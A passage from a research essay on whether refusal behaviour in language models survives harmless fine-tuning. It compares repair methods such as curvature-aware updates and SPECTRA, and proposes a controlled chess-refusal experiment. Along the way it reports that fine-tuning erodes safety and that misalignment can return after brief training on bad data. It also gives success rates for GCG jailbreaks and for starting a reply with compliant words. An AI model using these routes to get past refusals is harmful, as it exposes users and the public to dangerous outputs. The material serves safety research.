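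A pull towards pretraining also can't explain a finding in *Alignment Dynamics*. Models with the same safety rate differ in how quickly they become safe again, depending on how long their earlier safety training lasted. The researchers consider their findings compatible with elasticity, but say that something from alignment must also persist.

There is some direct evidence that harmless training moves models towards their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes chat models trained on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. One version was trained on the examples that produced the largest gradients in the aligned model, and another on examples with typical gradients. The large-gradient examples were mostly short answers to questions that the aligned model would have answered at length.

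| Model and training examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, typical gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, typical gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The large-gradient examples moved both models towards pretrained behaviour, but Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version. The researchers also compared the gradients with the direction in weight space that leads back to the pretrained model. In the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than typical ones, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.41, but there was no difference in the middle layers.

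Any claim that a model has recovered needs to specify which earlier behaviour it has returned to. A developer whose model has lost its refusals wants to restore its aligned behaviour, not its pretrained behaviour. In the three-stage experiments, "baseline" meant the model before safety training, so a model that rebounded towards baseline was losing the trait that safety training had added.

### Emergent misalignment in both directions

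Training on 120 examples of secure code realigned GPT-4o, and this is still the smallest well-documented amount of good data to reverse emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues used 40 examples, but answer length explains most of the effect. *Alignment Dynamics* also reports that a few training steps greatly reduced misalignment in its pretrained models.

We don't know n_first for any of these cases. This is the number of good examples that a model without earlier alignment would need, after the same bad training, to reach the same rate of good answers. Good behaviour may have survived in GPT-4o, since correct health advice restored good answers nearly as well as secure code did. The model apparently needed examples of good answers in general, rather than secure code in particular.

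Bad behaviour can also survive later training. In the three-stage experiments, benign training returned misaligned models to their baseline, but a few steps on the original bad data brought the misalignment back. Some misalignment can also remain after good training and appear when a prompt resembles the bad data. So a small n_return for good behaviour doesn't mean that the bad character only covers the model's true, good one, because the model may also be able to return quickly to the bad one.

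### Restoration methods as tests of survival

Some repair methods restore refusal without ordinary training on refusals. If they succeed with little information from outside the fine-tuned model, much of what produced refusal must have survived fine-tuning.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. Bach and colleagues compared each model's loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995 on harmful content in six models, but only between −0.06 and 0.51 on general instructions.

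A high correlation is weak evidence that refusal survived. If the losses on three harmful texts fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is still 1, even though every text has become much more likely. Some texts are also harder to predict than others for almost any language model, so a model that had never learned to refuse might also show a high correlation.

Their repair method searches for a change to the adapter that makes harmful text less likely and has little effect on the new task. The update is

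Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where ∇L_harm is the direction in which the loss on harmful examples rises fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss, mainly on the fine-tuning data. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the update in directions where the new task is sensitive and allows larger steps elsewhere. The method uses 306 harmful examples, 256 to estimate curvature and 50 to compute the gradient, and repeats the update three times.

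Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from zero to 24.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The repair lowered the rates to 3.0% in Llama and 1.5% in Qwen, but Llama's recovery was less complete than the ordinary test showed. When the researchers started its reply with four words of compliance, it went on to give a harmful answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% in the original model.

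The method doesn't copy the original model's answers, but each update also shrinks the adapter slightly, which moves the model towards the original. The original's weights are frozen beneath the adapter, so shrinking the adapter to zero would restore the original exactly. During the repair, the correlation between the Qwen model's losses on ordinary instructions and the original's rose from 0.01 to 0.46, so the model became more like the original on ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. To find out how much the harm gradient contributed, Bach and colleagues would need to compare the full method with shrinkage alone, and also apply the full method to a model that was never aligned.

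#### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

SPECTRA, a method from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, takes more from the original model. It finds the direction r in the original's activations that best controls refusal, then changes weight matrices in the fine-tuned model so that an output h becomes

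h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the update. As a made-up example, suppose r has length 1 and α is 0.5. If r · Πh is 2 on a harmful request, the update adds 1 along r. If it is 0.1 on a harmless request, the update adds 0.05.

SPECTRA takes a direction from the original model but relies on a signal in the fine-tuned model, so the update would add nothing if that signal were zero. A successful repair is therefore better evidence that some of the original distinction remains than a repair made by copying activations from the original. However, SPECTRA also amplifies the distinction and may recreate a link to refusal that fine-tuning had broken.

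The researchers tested five published models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after the repair. GCG is an attack that adds optimised text to a request to get past a model's refusals.

| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary requests | GCG attack | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
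| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Four of the five models still refused nearly all ordinary harmful requests before the repair, so SPECTRA mostly strengthened a trait they still had. The Gemma finance model is the clearest case of lost refusal. Its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so it hadn't regained safety by refusing everything.

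In a separate test, the researchers applied a simpler version of the update with the medical Llama model's own refusal direction. The GCG success rate fell from 31% to 25%, compared with 4% when they used the original model's direction at the same layer. The fine-tuned model still produced a usable signal, but measurements on that model alone did not reliably show where best to amplify it. Its own refusal direction was also less selective for harmful requests at the last token of the prompt.

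Chhabra and colleagues also found that, at layer 13 of this model, the attention and MLP outputs were about a quarter smaller along the refusal directions than in the original. Almost none of this reduction came from changes to the layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have been sending it a weaker signal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless fine-tuning disrupts refusal only near the output, though the evidence comes from one model.

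Other methods rely more heavily on the original model. Spectral Unforgetting restores some of the original model's weights. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, train on the word probabilities of a teacher built from the aligned and pretrained models, which could reinstall refusal even if none of it had survived. These methods may be useful to developers who have the original model, but their success is weak evidence of what remains in the fine-tuned one.

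### Models that never had the knowledge

Unlearning research comes closest to supplying the missing control. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once. Filtering did not affect the models' general abilities.

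They compared the filtered models with models that had been trained on the dangerous text and then given safeguards to suppress it. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the ones it produced before. This is meant to scramble the information that a linear probe could read.

The researchers then trained the models on biothreat text to bring the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with suppressed knowledge. If both figures refer to the same level of knowledge, S is above 0.9. Most of the suppressed knowledge must have survived the safeguards, even though one of them was designed to scramble its representation. Relearning can therefore reveal surviving knowledge that a frozen probe might miss.

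Refusal and other traits may behave differently from knowledge of biology. That knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a model that lacks them has to learn many of them from new text. A pretrained model may only need to connect two things it already knows to learn refusal, and LIMA suggests that this takes very few examples. When n_first is that small, a trait can have a low S even if it returns after only 10 examples.

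The original learning also happened at different stages. O'Brien and colleagues' suppressed models learned the biology in pretraining, whereas refusal usually comes from a much shorter alignment stage. A high S for knowledge shows that post-training can leave old knowledge intact, but not that downstream fine-tuning treats a recently trained value the same way.

### A test that would separate the accounts

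A better test would use a trait that pretraining is unlikely to have taught, such as declining to answer questions about chess. Researchers could make three models from the same pretrained one, with the same amount of alignment training:

- The chess model learns to answer ordinary questions and decline those about chess.
- The gardening model learns to decline questions about gardening but answers those about chess.
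- The plain model learns to answer questions on both subjects.

All three models would then receive the same downstream fine-tuning on answers to questions about many subjects, including chess and gardening, until each declines fewer than 2% of chess questions. Finally, the researchers would retrain each model to decline chess questions, using the same examples in the same order and testing it after every few examples. The target could be declining 80% of new chess questions but fewer than 5% of questions about other games, to rule out a model that declines everything.

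The gardening model is necessary because some of the saving may come from practice at declining to discuss a subject. Suppose the chess model needs 20 examples, the gardening model 40 and the plain model 200. S is then 0.9 compared with the plain model and 0.5 compared with the gardening model. The second figure is the better estimate of what survived from the chess training in particular.

The retraining examples should use different wording from the original refusals, so that a leftover preference for certain phrases isn't mistaken for the trait. They should also match the downstream answers in length, given what Rao and colleagues found. No step should use the model's weights or activations from before downstream fine-tuning. The researchers should repeat the experiment over several runs, with both adapters and full fine-tuning, and at several learning rates and durations.

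| Measurement | Overwriting account | Compartmentalized account |
|---|---|---|
| S against the gardening model | About 0 | Well above 0 |
| Neutral changes of prompt, before retraining | The chess model declines no more chess questions than the others | Only the chess model starts declining them again |
| Retraining on refusals about a fourth subject | Chess refusals return no more in the chess model than in the others | Chess refusals return mainly in the chess model |
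| An edit based only on the fine-tuned model | No more effect in the chess model than in the others | Restores chess refusals in the chess model at a smaller strength |
| Longer downstream fine-tuning | S is already near 0 after the trait disappears | S starts high and falls only if training later erodes the representations |

If S is high but changing the prompt has no effect, fine-tuning has suppressed the trait in every context and left its mechanism largely intact. An intermediate S would suggest partial damage. A low S is harder to interpret, because in the grammar experiments relearning slowed down even though a probe still worked almost perfectly. To interpret a low S, the researchers would need to run frozen probes and patching on the same models, after the relearning test so that the original model can't influence that test's result. If the probes fail and the chess model can't use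 its old activations either, overwriting is the better explanation.
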